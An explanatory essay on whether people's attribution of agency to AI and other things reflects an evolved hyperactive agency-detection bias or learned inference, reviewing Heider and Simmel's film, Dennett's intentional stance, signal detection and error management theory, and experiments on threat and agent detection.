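# Why people attribute agency to AI: evolved bias or learned inference

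## What counts as attributing agency to a machine, and when is it too much?

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the words they use for one another, saying that a chatbot "wants" to help or that a chess program "decides" to give up its queen. Psychologists use the term anthropomorphism for the wider habit of ascribing human-like traits, including mental states, to things that are not human. The habit is much older than computers, and people also ascribe anger to storms and stubbornness to cars. Attributing agency is one part of anthropomorphism. An agent is something that acts towards goals and adjusts its behaviour to reach them, so a mouse is an agent and a falling rock is not. Whether an AI system is an agent depends on how it behaves, and a person who calls it one may be right.

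There are two competing explanations for why people attribute agency to machines. According to the hyperactive agency detection hypothesis (HADD, from the "hyperactive agency detection device" it posits), humans evolved a mechanism biased towards detecting agents when the evidence is ambiguous, because overlooking a predator was more dangerous than fleeing from the wind. According to the other explanation, learned inference, people infer that agents and minds are present from the evidence in front of them and from expectations learned through experience and culture.

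A tendency can be both evolved and learned, since the mechanisms of learning also evolved. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, reject HADD but still argue in evolutionary terms. They argue that a readiness to see causal links on thin evidence is a by-product of a way of learning that is useful overall. They cite B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed superstitious-looking routines around the arrival of food. The pigeons picked up these routines from their experience in the cage, through a way of learning they had inherited. The disagreement is therefore about whether selection built in a bias towards seeing *agents* in particular, or whether people acquire that bias, where they have it, by more general means.

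### Four judgements in one remark

Suppose a programmer watches an AI coding assistant rerun a failing test for the sixth time and says, "Something in there is working on it. It's trying to get the tests to pass, it thinks the bug is in the parser, and it's getting frustrated." The programmer is making four judgements: that an agent is present, that it has a certain goal, that it has beliefs and intentions, and that it feels something. Any of the first three could be true while the next is false, and different facts are relevant to each.

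The claim that an agent is present is about what is there or what caused an event. Someone who mistakes a branch for an intruder is wrong, and can check with a torch. For software, the claim depends on whether the output comes from a system that adjusts what it does to reach an outcome or from something like a recording. The claim that the assistant's goal is to pass tests is correct if that goal explains its behaviour better than other descriptions do. An observer can probe this by blocking the assistant's usual route and watching what it does instead.

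Attributing a belief to a machine is a stronger claim than attributing a goal to it. If the assistant thinks that the bug is in the parser, it must be in some state that concerns the parser, that could be mistaken, and that steers what it does next. Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that one can see something as an agent with goals without reasoning about its beliefs at all, and many non-human animals seem to do so. Working out what another mind believes takes much more effort.

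Persistence and a change of tactics do little to support the last part of the remark, about frustration, because we would expect both from a system that pursues a goal, whether or not it feels anything. Evidence of feeling would have to come with a theory of which physical or computational processes give rise to it, and there is no agreed theory of that kind.

A human-like appearance doesn't settle any of the four. Pareidolia, or seeing faces in clouds or on the front of a robot, may prompt social expectations, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from attributing mental states or moral standing. Small children know that a doll with a very human face is not alive, while adults ascribe intentions to the weather, which has no face or body.

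Researchers have not consistently made these distinctions. An expert group complained in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024) that the field's terminology "lacks consistency". Two research teams can both report that people attribute minds to robots even though one asked about goals and the other about pain.

### The film of two triangles and a disc

The classic demonstration of how readily people talk about agents is a film of moving shapes, about two and a half minutes long, which Heider and Simmel described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangular "house" with a door. The triangles fight, and the large one chases the disc around inside the house until the small one opens the door and the disc escapes. They shut the large triangle in, but it gets out, chases them twice round the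 house, loses them and breaks the walls. Heider and Simmel also summarized the film in words for actions, as this summary does, because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow.

They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women. The 34 viewers in the first group only had to write down what happened. Thirty-three of them described living beings, nearly always people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The other viewer described rectangles and openings until almost the end of her report, where she called the large triangle "he".

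The 36 viewers in the second group were told to treat the movements as the actions of persons, and then answered questions such as what kind of person the big triangle was. Thirty-five of them (97%) used words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". This shows how closely the viewers agreed about the triangle's character, but not how readily people find a character in a triangle unprompted, because the instructions had already told them to see the shapes as persons.

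A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied widely. One viewer saw Man struggling with Woman, Evil and a cell that stood for Fate; another saw a married couple arguing over a child. So the viewers' reports depended on the details of the motion, rather than on a stock drama applied to any moving shapes. For example, viewers always saw the figures push the door, never the reverse. Heider and Simmel explained this by noting that the figures move by themselves elsewhere in the film and the door never does. If the door had moved alone and the triangle had not, they expected viewers to see the door push the triangle.

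Defenders of HADD have used the film as evidence that people over-detect agents. Willard and Russell-Wilks object that the experimenters built cues of agency into it. Only living things and imitations of them move the way the shapes do, and when later researchers changed or removed the cues, viewers stopped seeing agents or could hardly interpret the scene. The original viewers were describing the scene they thought someone had meant to portray, and did not believe that the shapes were alive and in love. On this reading, they detected the minds of the experimenters.

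Most of this objection seems right. One of the reports that Heider and Simmel printed is openly a joke. Its writer introduces the small triangle and the disc as "Lovers in the two-dimensional world, no doubt" and regrets having missed their exact conversation. But nobody in 1944 asked the viewers what they believed, so that part of the objection is an inference, though a safe one. The objection also leaves out the experience of watching. The original paper calls the impression that one triangle hits the other "phenomenally compelling". A viewer can have that impression, and find it the natural way to describe the film, while knowing that she is looking at cardboard. Popular accounts tend to treat the impression as a belief. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes a circle that seems to want to escape because it moves off just before another reaches it, and concludes that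 the viewer has "granted them minds".

### Belief and as-if description

Talking as if a thing had a mind can be useful even when the speaker has no view about whether it has one. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) argued this using the example of a chess-playing computer. An opponent could in principle predict its next move by tracing the electrical state of every part (the physical stance) or, if they knew the program, by working through its instructions (the design stance). But by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for either method, even for their designers. The opponent could still ask which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate and the information the machine has about the board. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

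Dennett argued that predicting a computer's behavior from its supposed beliefs involves the same calculation whether or not it *really* has beliefs or is conscious. He called a similar use of the intentional stance, on imagined creatures from another planet, "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing". The stance can also be applied to simple things. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) recalls an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. The advice was sound, and nobody had to believe that lightning has wants to use it.

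People can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but whether it improves their predictions is an objective matter. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. He argues that the stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs to fit.

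Dennett also argued, more contentiously, that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in rich detail is a believer, and that there is nothing further to find out. He thought it hopeless to try to separate systems that really have beliefs from those that people merely treat as having them. On his view, the remaining differences are of degree. A thermostat has a state that could be called a belief that the room is too cold, but if the same device were connected to a water tank, that state would be about the water level instead. As the device is given several ways of sensing the cold, knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer and fewer other interpretations of its states fit. Dennett admitted that his arguments had won few converts. A stricter realist would say that beliefs are definite inner states, and that a system might lack them even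 if the stance predicts its behaviour well.

How much a speaker commits to in saying that a machine wants something is a separate question from whether the machine has that state. An engineer may speak loosely of what a program "wants" when the program does pursue a goal, and a user may mean the word literally and be mistaken. Researchers can't tell how literally people mean such words from the way they predict a machine's behaviour. On the instrumentalist reading of Dennett that Datteri (2025) discusses, two people who ascribe the same mental states to a robot will expect the same behaviour from it even if only one of them thinks the states exist. The way people treat the machine is ambiguous too. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, start from the puzzle that people regard social robots as designed artefacts yet willingly interact with them as if they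 were real agents, and they resolve it by letting the same person use both stances. To find out what people believe, a researcher has to ask them, in words that distinguish a manner of speaking from a literal claim.

### How to show that an attribution goes too far

Overattribution is ascribing more agency or mind to a system than the evidence about it supports. Some writing about AI assumes that people overattribute without showing it. *LLMorphism* (2026) proposes that people take fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind, which is plausible, since for most of history such language came almost only from humans. The paper then attributes the anthropomorphising of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to the "overapplication" of this rule. The studies it cites at that point are evidence that users attribute mental states to the models, but showing that users attribute too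 much would also require evidence about the models themselves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that fluent dialogue can make computational processes "appear as understanding, intention, or care", which seems to assume that a computational process could not also be an intention. The assumption may hold for care, but applied to intention it takes for granted that Dennett is wrong.

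Before saying that someone has attributed too much agency to a system, we need to know which of the four judgements they made and whether they meant it. We can then compare that judgement with what is true of the system. People can also make the opposite mistake, such as denying that a system has goals when it does.

When the truth is known, psychologists' standard way to measure a tendency to see too much is signal detection theory, which applies to yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. For example, a viewer might watch 200 short night-time recordings of a bush, 100 with an animal moving behind the leaves and 100 with only wind. Answering "animal" is a hit if there is one and a false alarm if there is only wind. The theory assumes that each recording gives the viewer some amount of inner evidence, which varies from trial to trial, and that the viewer says "animal" whenever that evidence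 exceeds a personal threshold, called the criterion.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, stress that hits and false alarms each mix two things. One is sensitivity, written d′: how far apart the evidence from animals and the evidence from wind lie on average, in standard deviations. The other is response bias, written c: how far the criterion lies from the neutral point that favours neither answer. The formulas are

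d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 90% becomes 1.28, while 30% and 10% become −0.52 and −1.28. A positive c is a lean towards "no" and a negative c a lean towards "yes". Here are two observers:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
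| Observer A | 70% | 10% | 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.8 | −½ × (0.52 − 1.28) ≈ +0.38 |
| Observer B | 90% | 30% | 1.28 + 0.52 ≈ 1.8 | −½ × (1.28 − 0.52) ≈ −0.38 |

A and B tell animals from wind equally well, and each gets 160 of the 200 recordings right. But A is cautious and reports an animal 80 times, while B is liberal and reports one 120 times, so the word "hyperactive" fits only B.

Many false alarms do not by themselves show a bias. Suppose only 50 recordings in 1,000 contain an animal. At the same rates, cautious A will report 35 real animals and 95 that are not there. Nearly three quarters of A's reports will be wrong, even though A leans towards "no". Stories of people who mistook the wind for a prowler are therefore no evidence of a bias unless we also know how often they heard the wind and correctly ignored it.

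Researchers also could not tell from a negative c where the bias came from, because people's criteria change with instructions and stakes. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the way a judge defines reasonable doubt changes jurors' willingness to convict without changing their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. The measure d′ is independent of bias only if both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal spread, and researchers cannot check this with a plain yes-or-no task.

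The larger limitation for AI is that the method requires someone to know the correct answers. Whoever made the recordings knows which ones contain an animal. Similarly, an experimenter can know whether a person or a program is answering in a chat window, and can sometimes establish what outcome a program pursues. But nobody knows whether a language model feels anything, so researchers can't yet count hits and false alarms on that question.

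## Why might evolution have made people see too many agents?

The idea that people evolved to see too many agents began as a theory of religion. While writing about a new religious movement in Japan, the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie noticed that it resembled other religions mainly in treating the world as humanlike. In a 1980 article he proposed that all religion is a kind of anthropomorphism, and his *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) set out to explain why anthropomorphism is so common. People constantly have to interpret ambiguous sights and sounds. Guthrie argued that they do best to start with the interpretation that would matter most if true, and that this is usually a living thing, above all another human. A hiker risks far more by mistaking a bear for a boulder than by mistaking a boulder for a bear.

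Guthrie compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should try to believe in God because the possible reward is so much greater than the possible loss. In Guthrie's account, perception makes such bets involuntarily and mostly unconsciously. Runners take distant fire hydrants for dogs, and cats take fluttering leaves for prey. When a lawn sprinkler hit Guthrie's legs during a downpour, he mistook it for rain and felt indignant at the unfairness of the weather. He placed gods and spirits on a continuum of humanlike beings that also included gremlins and HAL, the fictional computer.

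Guthrie rejected two older explanations for why people see the world as humanlike. One was that it comforts them, but many of the beings they imagine are frightening. The other was that people use what they know best, themselves, to explain what they know less well. He replied that people's knowledge of themselves is no more reliable than their knowledge of other things.

The psychologist Justin Barrett gave the idea its best-known form, and the name "hyperactive agent detection device", in *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000). Willard and Russell-Wilks describe his view as being that the device's mistakes help to explain why people believe in gods. In the 2000 article and a 2004 book, Barrett used the device to explain both where such beliefs come from and why believers keep them. He did not offer it as the whole explanation. In *Cognitive Science of Religion* (2007), he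 lists "explanatory non-exclusivism" among the marks of the field, and he and a colleague later pointed out that people who hear leaves rustle usually dismiss the false alarm rather than invent a god. Willard and Russell-Wilks add that many gods have no body, so no one could mistake a moving branch for one. Even if the device exists, something else has to turn a few of its false alarms into lasting beliefs.

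### What the hypothesis claims

Everyone agrees that people sometimes see agents that are not there. Defenders of HADD also claim that humans inherit a mechanism specialised for detecting agents. Guthrie's bet does not strictly require such a mechanism, because people with a general strategy of trying the most important interpretation first would also mistakenly see many agents, since agents are often what matters most.

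Defenders of HADD also claim that the mechanism defaults to "agent" when the evidence is ambiguous. In signal detection terms, this predicts a negative c for any d′.

In some versions of this explanation, the bias also grows under threat. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, argue that missing a danger does the most harm when a person is alone, ill or otherwise unprotected, so selection should have made protective biases stronger in response to cues such as darkness. In one experiment they cite, mostly white participants who had watched frightening film clips saw more anger in neutral male faces, especially those of Black and Arab men. That experiment tested how fear affects the way people read real faces. Later laboratory studies have directly tested whether fear also makes people see agents where there are none.

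### The cost argument

The evolutionary case rests on a simple calculation. Suppose that a forager hears a rustle in the grass, and that *p* is the probability that an agent made it. If she reacts as though an agent is there, she pays the cost of a false alarm, *F*, whenever there is none. Her average cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If she ignores the rustle, she pays the cost of a miss, *M*, whenever there is an agent, and her average cost is *pM*. Reacting is cheaper when

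*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The losses from a false alarm and a miss are both measured against the right response in the same situation, so *M* can include a lost opportunity as well as an injury. If a forager loses 1 unit of energy from a false alarm and 99 from a miss, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. Suppose that agents cause 2 of every 100 rustles. A forager who reacts to every rustle loses 98 units to false alarms, while one who ignores them all loses 198 units to misses. Reacting every time is therefore the better choice, even though it is wrong 98% of the time.

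The imbalance does not have to be this large to lower the threshold substantially. The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 33% when a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and 10% when it is nine times as bad. Making a miss 99 times as bad lowers the threshold only another nine percentage points, to 1%. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, emphasise that most of the effect on behaviour comes from the first small difference in how bad the errors are.

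According to Haselton and Nettle's error management theory, selection favoured a bias towards whichever kind of error was consistently less harmful in the ancestral past. They calculate how much evidence an animal should require before it reacts. Suppose that nine in ten long, thin objects on the ground are sticks and the rest are snakes, and that a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The animal should then jump back even from a sight that a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce. But if snakes are rare and not very dangerous, the same formula gives a bias *against* detecting them.

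The direction of the bias therefore depends on how much each error harmed our ancestors, and nobody has measured that. A forager who keeps fleeing from the wind goes hungry. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a model of foraging animals in which overestimating the risk of predators helps only within a certain zone, where it harms the animal less than being eaten would. The paper also gives the chance that two errors were equally harmful throughout evolution as "essentially zero", and concludes that biases of this kind should be the norm. The theory thus applies very widely, but a plausible story about harms is also easy to find for almost any bias, so the story alone is weak evidence that the bias exists.

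### Cautious action without false belief

McKay and Efferson raised a more basic objection, that fleeing from harmless rustles doesn't require a false belief. The forager who fled from all 100 rustles could have known exactly how many came from agents and still fled, because 2% was above her threshold. They give the example of George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that a 1% chance of success is worth taking. If he knows that 2% of women are receptive, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time. An observer might conclude that he overestimates his appeal, even though his estimate is correct.

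McKay and Efferson distinguish a behavioural bias, in which someone makes one kind of error more often than the other, from a cognitive bias, in which someone's beliefs depart systematically from what the evidence supports. When one error does more harm than the other, selection should favour a behavioural bias, but it does not follow that selection favoured a cognitive one. Haselton and Nettle had blurred the difference by defining "adopting a belief" as behaving *or* reasoning as if it were true. By that definition, a body that coughs when there is nothing to cough up has adopted a belief about its airways. McKay and Efferson see no reason to infer a mistaken belief, since a needless cough does much less harm than disease.

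The objection matters a great deal for HADD because its defenders want to explain why people *believe* in agents that do not exist. Running from a rustle that is probably the wind does not bring a person closer to believing in a spirit of the grass. Similarly, someone might be polite to a chatbot on the small chance that it minds rudeness, while thinking it almost certainly does not.

Researchers also cannot infer the cause of cautious behaviour from the behaviour alone. McKay and Efferson show that a person could become more cautious by thinking danger more likely, by thinking it more harmful to miss a danger, or by becoming surer that she is in a situation where missing one would do harm at all. Infinitely many combinations of these changes would produce the same behaviour. Evidence that people grow jumpier in the dark has the same problem, because someone who accurately judged the dark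 to be more dangerous would also grow jumpier.

All else being equal, accurate beliefs combined with caution should serve people better than distorted beliefs. For example, people tend to judge that an approaching sound will reach them sooner than it really will, and error management theorists explain this by saying that being ready too early is better than being ready too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to know the true arrival time and choose to get ready early. A distorted estimate helps only if something prevents people from forming accurate ones. They think such a constraint is possible, and that without one, error management theory only restates the economists' theory of rational choice under risk. But they note a difficulty for evolutionary psychologists, who tend to see the mind as a collection of separate specialised modules. If modules are independent,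 selection should be able to perfect one without damaging another. The remaining possibility they suggest is that the brain circuits needed for accurate inference require too many resources.

### Why selection might have distorted beliefs anyway

Johnson and colleagues try to explain why evolution might have biased animals' beliefs instead of only making them cautious. They accept that caution alone would be enough for an animal that could accurately estimate how likely and how harmful its errors were, but argue that real animals rarely have the information. An animal may not even notice its errors, let alone their effects on its survival and offspring, and combining many uncertain estimates introduces further mistakes. A built-in bias might be faster than a calculation and demand less of the brain. It might also have been easier to evolve, since selection modifies what an animal already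 has and cannot take a population through a stage at which its members do worse, even if that stage would lead to a better design.

These are reasons why distorted beliefs could have evolved, but Johnson and colleagues do not show that distorted beliefs about agents did. They correctly point out that people are generally poor at reasoning with probabilities, but poor reasoning could just as well lead people to overlook agents. The argument from speed may also support something weaker than a false belief. A startle reflex is very fast, but the startled person can still conclude a second later that it was only the wind.

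Haselton and Nettle make a different argument, against the view that such biases are learned. In experiments they cite, people overestimated how often electric shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. Outlets and cars are a greater danger to most people today than snakes are, so a bias learned from modern life should apply to outlets and cars instead. Haselton and Nettle conclude that it is implausible to treat such biases as a general product of individual or cultural learning.

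This argument is good for snakes but much weaker for agents. Other people are as important now as they ever were, and everyone has years of experience with them, so someone who learned from modern life to expect agents might behave the same way as someone who inherited the expectation. Haselton and Nettle also allow that local conditions can shape what some evolved biases are about. They suggest that people might be overconfident about hunting in one culture and about success at college in another. They do not establish that agency detection is more like fear of snakes than like overconfidence.

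Their direct evidence about agents is thin. Following Guthrie, they describe someone who finds twigs in an improbably neat pattern and suspects that a person arranged them. But such a pattern is good evidence of a person, so the suspicion shows no bias. They also cite Heider and Simmel's film, in which the experimenters had made the shapes move like living things, and a study of Germans and Amazonian Indians, *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*. Accurate judgments in two very different cultures may well point to an inherited ability, but they don't show a tendency to see too many agents.

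### How strong would the bias have to be?

Even if people have a cognitive bias towards seeing agents, learning from experience might correct it. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) presents a mathematical model of when a biased learner's beliefs move away from the truth.

In the model, the world is in one of two states, which can stand for an agent in the bushes and no agent. The learner starts with a prior probability *p* that an agent is there. She then perceives a signal, such as a sound, that points to one state or the other. She thinks signals are correct with probability *q*, which is more than a half, and she revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. But when there is no agent, the signal she perceives is correct with probability only *q* −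 *a*, where *a* is the strength of a bias she does not know she has.

When no agent is present, the next signal will on average push her belief the wrong way if, and only if,

*p* < *a*/(2*q* − 1).

Her belief in an agent rises on average when she perceives "agent" signals more often than she expected. With no agent there, she perceives an "agent" signal with probability 1 − *q* + *a*. Given her prior, she expected one with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 1 − *q* + *p*(2*q* − 1). The first probability is higher than the second when *a* is greater than *p*(2*q* − 1).

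A learner with *q* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.1 hears an agent in 20% of empty bushes. If she starts out thinking an agent is as likely as not, she expects to hear one in half of the bushes. She hears fewer than that, so her belief falls towards the truth despite her bias. Her belief rises on average only if she starts out giving an agent a chance below the threshold of 0.1/0.8, or 1/8.

A learner with *q* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.2 has a threshold of 0.2/0.2, or 1, so her belief in an agent will tend to rise from any starting point short of certainty. She hears agents in 60% of empty bushes, which is slightly more often than she would expect even if she were almost sure that an agent was there.

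Efferson and colleagues conclude that only a relatively strong bias consistently drives beliefs away from the truth. This is right, but they overstate it in the case where *q* is 0.9. They give 0.1 as the largest possible value of the bias *a* in that case, but their own definition allows any value up to *q*. With a bias of 0.8, the threshold would again be 1. But that learner would hear an agent in 90% of empty bushes, and it is hard to believe that anyone's perception is that bad. The model also assumes that people never discover their bias. A person who noticed how often her alarms were false could start to discount them, and then even a strong bias would distort her beliefs less.

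Researchers are most likely to detect a weak bias when people's beliefs are already close to the truth, because the bias then makes those beliefs less accurate.

### Guessing red or blue

Efferson and colleagues also ran an experiment based on the model, with 670 participants at the University of Zurich. In each round, one participant rolled a die out of sight of the others. A 1 or 2 made the state "red", and any other number made it "blue". The others, usually 34 people, then took turns guessing the colour. Before guessing, each saw a private signal that was right 60% of the time.

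In half the treatments, participants gained 3 Swiss francs for a correct guess and lost 3 for a wrong one. In the other half, the stakes doubled to 6 francs when the state was red. Compared with a correct guess, missing red then cost participants 12 francs, while wrongly guessing red cost them 6.

A participant with accurate beliefs who sees a red signal should put the chance of red at 43%. With equal costs, she needs more than 50% before guessing red, so she should guess blue. With unequal costs, the threshold is 6/(6 + 12), or 33%, so she should guess red with the same belief. Real participants were less exact, but changing the costs raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. Most of the extra red guesses were errors, because the state was usually blue.

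The experimenters tested for HADD by changing a few words. In half the treatments, the descriptions of the red state read "We will reward you" or "We will punish you" instead of telling participants that their income would rise or fall by a certain amount. This wording was meant to associate red with an unseen agent who rewards and punishes. If people have an evolved bias to be wary of such agents, it should have led them to guess red more often, even though it didn't affect the money.

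The wording had no detectable effect on participants who faced equal costs and could not see anyone else's guesses. The estimate for this group was an increase of 2.6 percentage points in red guesses, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 6.5. The corresponding estimate for unequal costs was an increase of 41 points.

In half the treatments, participants could see the guesses made before theirs, and they tended to follow the majority. When the unequal costs offset the rarity of red, following the majority made guesses more alike within groups and more different between them. In simulations of the same situation with unbiased learners, some groups converged on the right answer and others on the wrong one. A whole community can therefore come to share an error if the early guesses are wrong, even when none of its members has a biased mind.

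The prime's failure is only weak evidence against HADD. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that people may have the bias and that the wording may not have activated it, or may have activated it too weakly to measure. The wording also suggested a hidden agent rather indirectly. Participants knew in every treatment that experimenters were paying them, and they had to guess a colour. A more direct test would show people ambiguous evidence, make both kinds of error equally costly, and ask them whether an agent is there.

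## Do experiments find that people detect agents that are not there?

*The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) came close to this more direct test. In six experiments, 233 people, most of them students in Amsterdam, judged whether noisy clips or sounds contained a human being, or whether moving shapes were acting on purpose. They were not penalised for either kind of error. The experimenters also compared people's answers under some kind of threat with answers in a calmer setting. If HADD is right, people should lean towards answering "present", and more so when they are afraid.

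### Looking for a person among moving dots

In four of the experiments, participants watched two-second clips of white dots moving on a black screen. Half the clips contained twelve dots that moved like the joints of a person walking on a treadmill. In the other half, the twelve dots moved in the same ways but from scrambled positions, so they no longer formed a figure. Another 48, 96 or 192 dots moved around them to make the figure harder to see. After each clip, participants had to say whether they had perceived a human agent. The experimenters told them to trust their first impression if they were unsure.

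The experimenters created a threat by either showing pictures of things like snakes, guns and knives before each clip or playing Penderecki's *Threnody to the Victims of Hiroshima* throughout. In another experiment, people wearing virtual reality headsets explored a dark basement and an alien desert while listening to bursts of white noise. Half the bursts contained a man's voice saying a number in Dutch. The remaining experiment used moving shapes like Heider and Simmel's.

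| Threat and comparison | Task | People tested | Average anxiety (1 to 5), threat v. comparison | Overall lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and guns v. skydivers and fireworks | Walker in dots | 30 | Not measured | Absent |
| Snakes and guns v. dirty toilets and cockroaches | Walker in dots | 33 | 1.87 v. 2.00 | Absent |
| Horror music v. calm music, same people | Walker in dots | 31 | 2.55 v. 1.87 | Absent |
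| Horror music v. calm music, separate groups | Walker in dots | 63 | Not reported | Absent |
| Horror music v. calm music | Intention in moving shapes | 45 | 1.49 v. 1.13 | Present |
| Virtual basement v. virtual desert | Voice in noise | 31 | 2.82 v. 1.80 | Absent |

The threat did not significantly change participants' lean towards answering "present" or "absent" in any of the six experiments. They actually reported slightly more voices in the desert than in the basement, but the difference could have been chance. In all five experiments that asked about a human, participants leaned towards "absent".

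Across the experiments, participants still made many false alarms, reporting an agent or an intention in 26.1% of the trials that had none. This is compatible with a lean towards "absent" because misses were even more common. Someone with this false-alarm rate who got 66.8% of the clips right, the average in the experiment with skydivers and fireworks, would miss about 40% of the real walkers and have a c of about +0.2.

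If people default to "agent" when the evidence is ambiguous, more noise should also bias them towards answering "present". In the voice experiment, louder noise biased them further towards "absent", and in the other experiments the number of dots made no reliable difference. The paper's general discussion describes the opposite trend, but its reported results do not show it.

The experimenters asked people what they had *perceived*, so someone who saw only a swirl of dots would truthfully answer "no", even if she suspected that a walker was there. The results therefore count against the claim that people see or hear agents by default, but they provide little evidence about how cautiously people would act on a suspicion.

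### When the question is about intention

The experiment with moving shapes had a different result. Participants watched six-second clips in which shapes moved with a purpose (one might chase another), moved mechanically (bouncing off each other and the walls like balls), or wandered at random. They saw intention in 96.2% of the purposeful clips, 10.3% of the mechanical ones and 55.1% of the random ones.

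Maij and colleagues describe the lean towards "intentional" as small and close to zero, but their own averages seem to show a larger one. If the random and mechanical clips both count as trials without intention, as they did in the paper, the false-alarm rate is 32.7% and the usual formula gives a c of about −0.66. This is the paper's best evidence for over-detection, and it fits Lisdorf's 2007 suggestion that people are too ready to see intentions rather than agents.

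But participants may have been responding to a real cue. The makers of the random clips had kept the figures from touching so that they wouldn't seem to pass through each other. Figures that change direction by themselves and never collide look somewhat as if they are avoiding each other. When the figures obeyed the laws of physics, participants rarely saw intention in them.

Horror music did not make people see intention more often, but it did make them rate the purposeful movements as more negative, at 7.02 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.56 under calm music. They also became slightly worse at telling intentional movement from other movement, perhaps because the music distracted them.

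### Were people frightened enough?

Defenders of HADD could object that nobody in these experiments was in danger. The pictures of snakes and guns made people no more anxious than pictures of dirty toilets, and even in the virtual basement average anxiety stayed below the middle of the scale. The threats were also unrelated to the task, since a picture of a knife gives no reason to think that a person is hiding among some dots. The experiments were small, too. Maij and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a fairly large effect, about three quarters of a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a modest one.

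They acknowledge that stronger threats might have worked, but argue that a *hyper*sensitive device should respond to a small increase in anxiety. This argument is only partly convincing, since a device could be sensitive to rustling leaves but not to unpleasant music. Still, the mildness of the threats does not explain why people leaned towards "absent". A bias that appears only in real danger, as a defender might propose, would not explain Guthrie's opening examples of fire hydrants and lawn sprinklers.

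Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, made the agents themselves the threat. They sent Czech and Slovak volunteers into a dark, foggy virtual forest for five minutes and told them to press a button whenever they felt they had detected one of the beings that lived there. They told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, but led both groups to expect the same number. The forest was empty. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and had 199 participants left after excluding those who had guessed the study's purpose.

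The warning did make people more anxious. Those who expected hostile beings averaged 4.89 detections, against 3.08 for the others. However, the standard deviations were larger than the averages, and one participant pressed the button 61 times. A test based on ranks, which is better suited to such skewed data, gave *p* = .060. This means that a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the warning had no effect, just above the usual 5% cutoff.

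This result leaves open whether threat has an effect. Szymanek and colleagues ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any effect big enough to matter, with the limit set at 0.92 button presses. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.19 extra presses in the hostile group, so a difference well above the limit remained possible. The interval excludes zero, which would suggest an effect, but it comes from a method poorly suited to skewed data. The researchers suspect that they may have underestimated the effect of threat.

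Anxious participants in both groups also reported more beings, with a correlation of 0.24. But they filled in the anxiety questionnaire after leaving the forest, so thinking a being was nearby could have made them anxious.

About 65% of participants pressed the button at least once. This is weak evidence of a built-in bias, because the experimenters had told them that the forest was inhabited. The forest contained no agents, so there were no hits to count and nobody can calculate c. Most of the reports came from sounds, and some participants realised that they had mistaken their own avatar's footsteps for someone else's. Only three reports described seeing a being. Several participants heard something but didn't press the button because they thought that only a sighting would count, and they later regretted it.

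Szymanek and colleagues offer another defence of HADD, which is that it may protect people from predators precisely by working all the time, whether or not they feel threatened. The experiments on fear would then be irrelevant. But a device that is always on should also bias calm people towards answering "present", and Maij and colleagues found the reverse with walkers and voices. Defenders cannot answer the evidence on threat by saying that the bias works without fear and also answer the evidence on calm participants by saying that it needs fear.

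### Volcanoes, lost control and awe

Some experiments have linked threat to agency. Maij and colleagues report that Nieuwboer, van Schie and Wigboldus (2015) found people attributing more intention to threatening natural events, such as a volcanic eruption, than to harmless ones, such as a sunset. This is a different judgement from the one in the dots experiments, since nobody doubts that the volcano is there. People may also look harder for an explanation of an eruption because it is more sudden and damaging than a sunset. Szymanek and colleagues add that van Elk, who in 2021 disclosed a set of previously unpublished results, had also found more agency detection under threat. They object that in both cases the threat was unconnected to the detection task. They see the same flaw in the null results of Maij and colleagues, so the objection gives no reason to trust one set of results more than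 the other.

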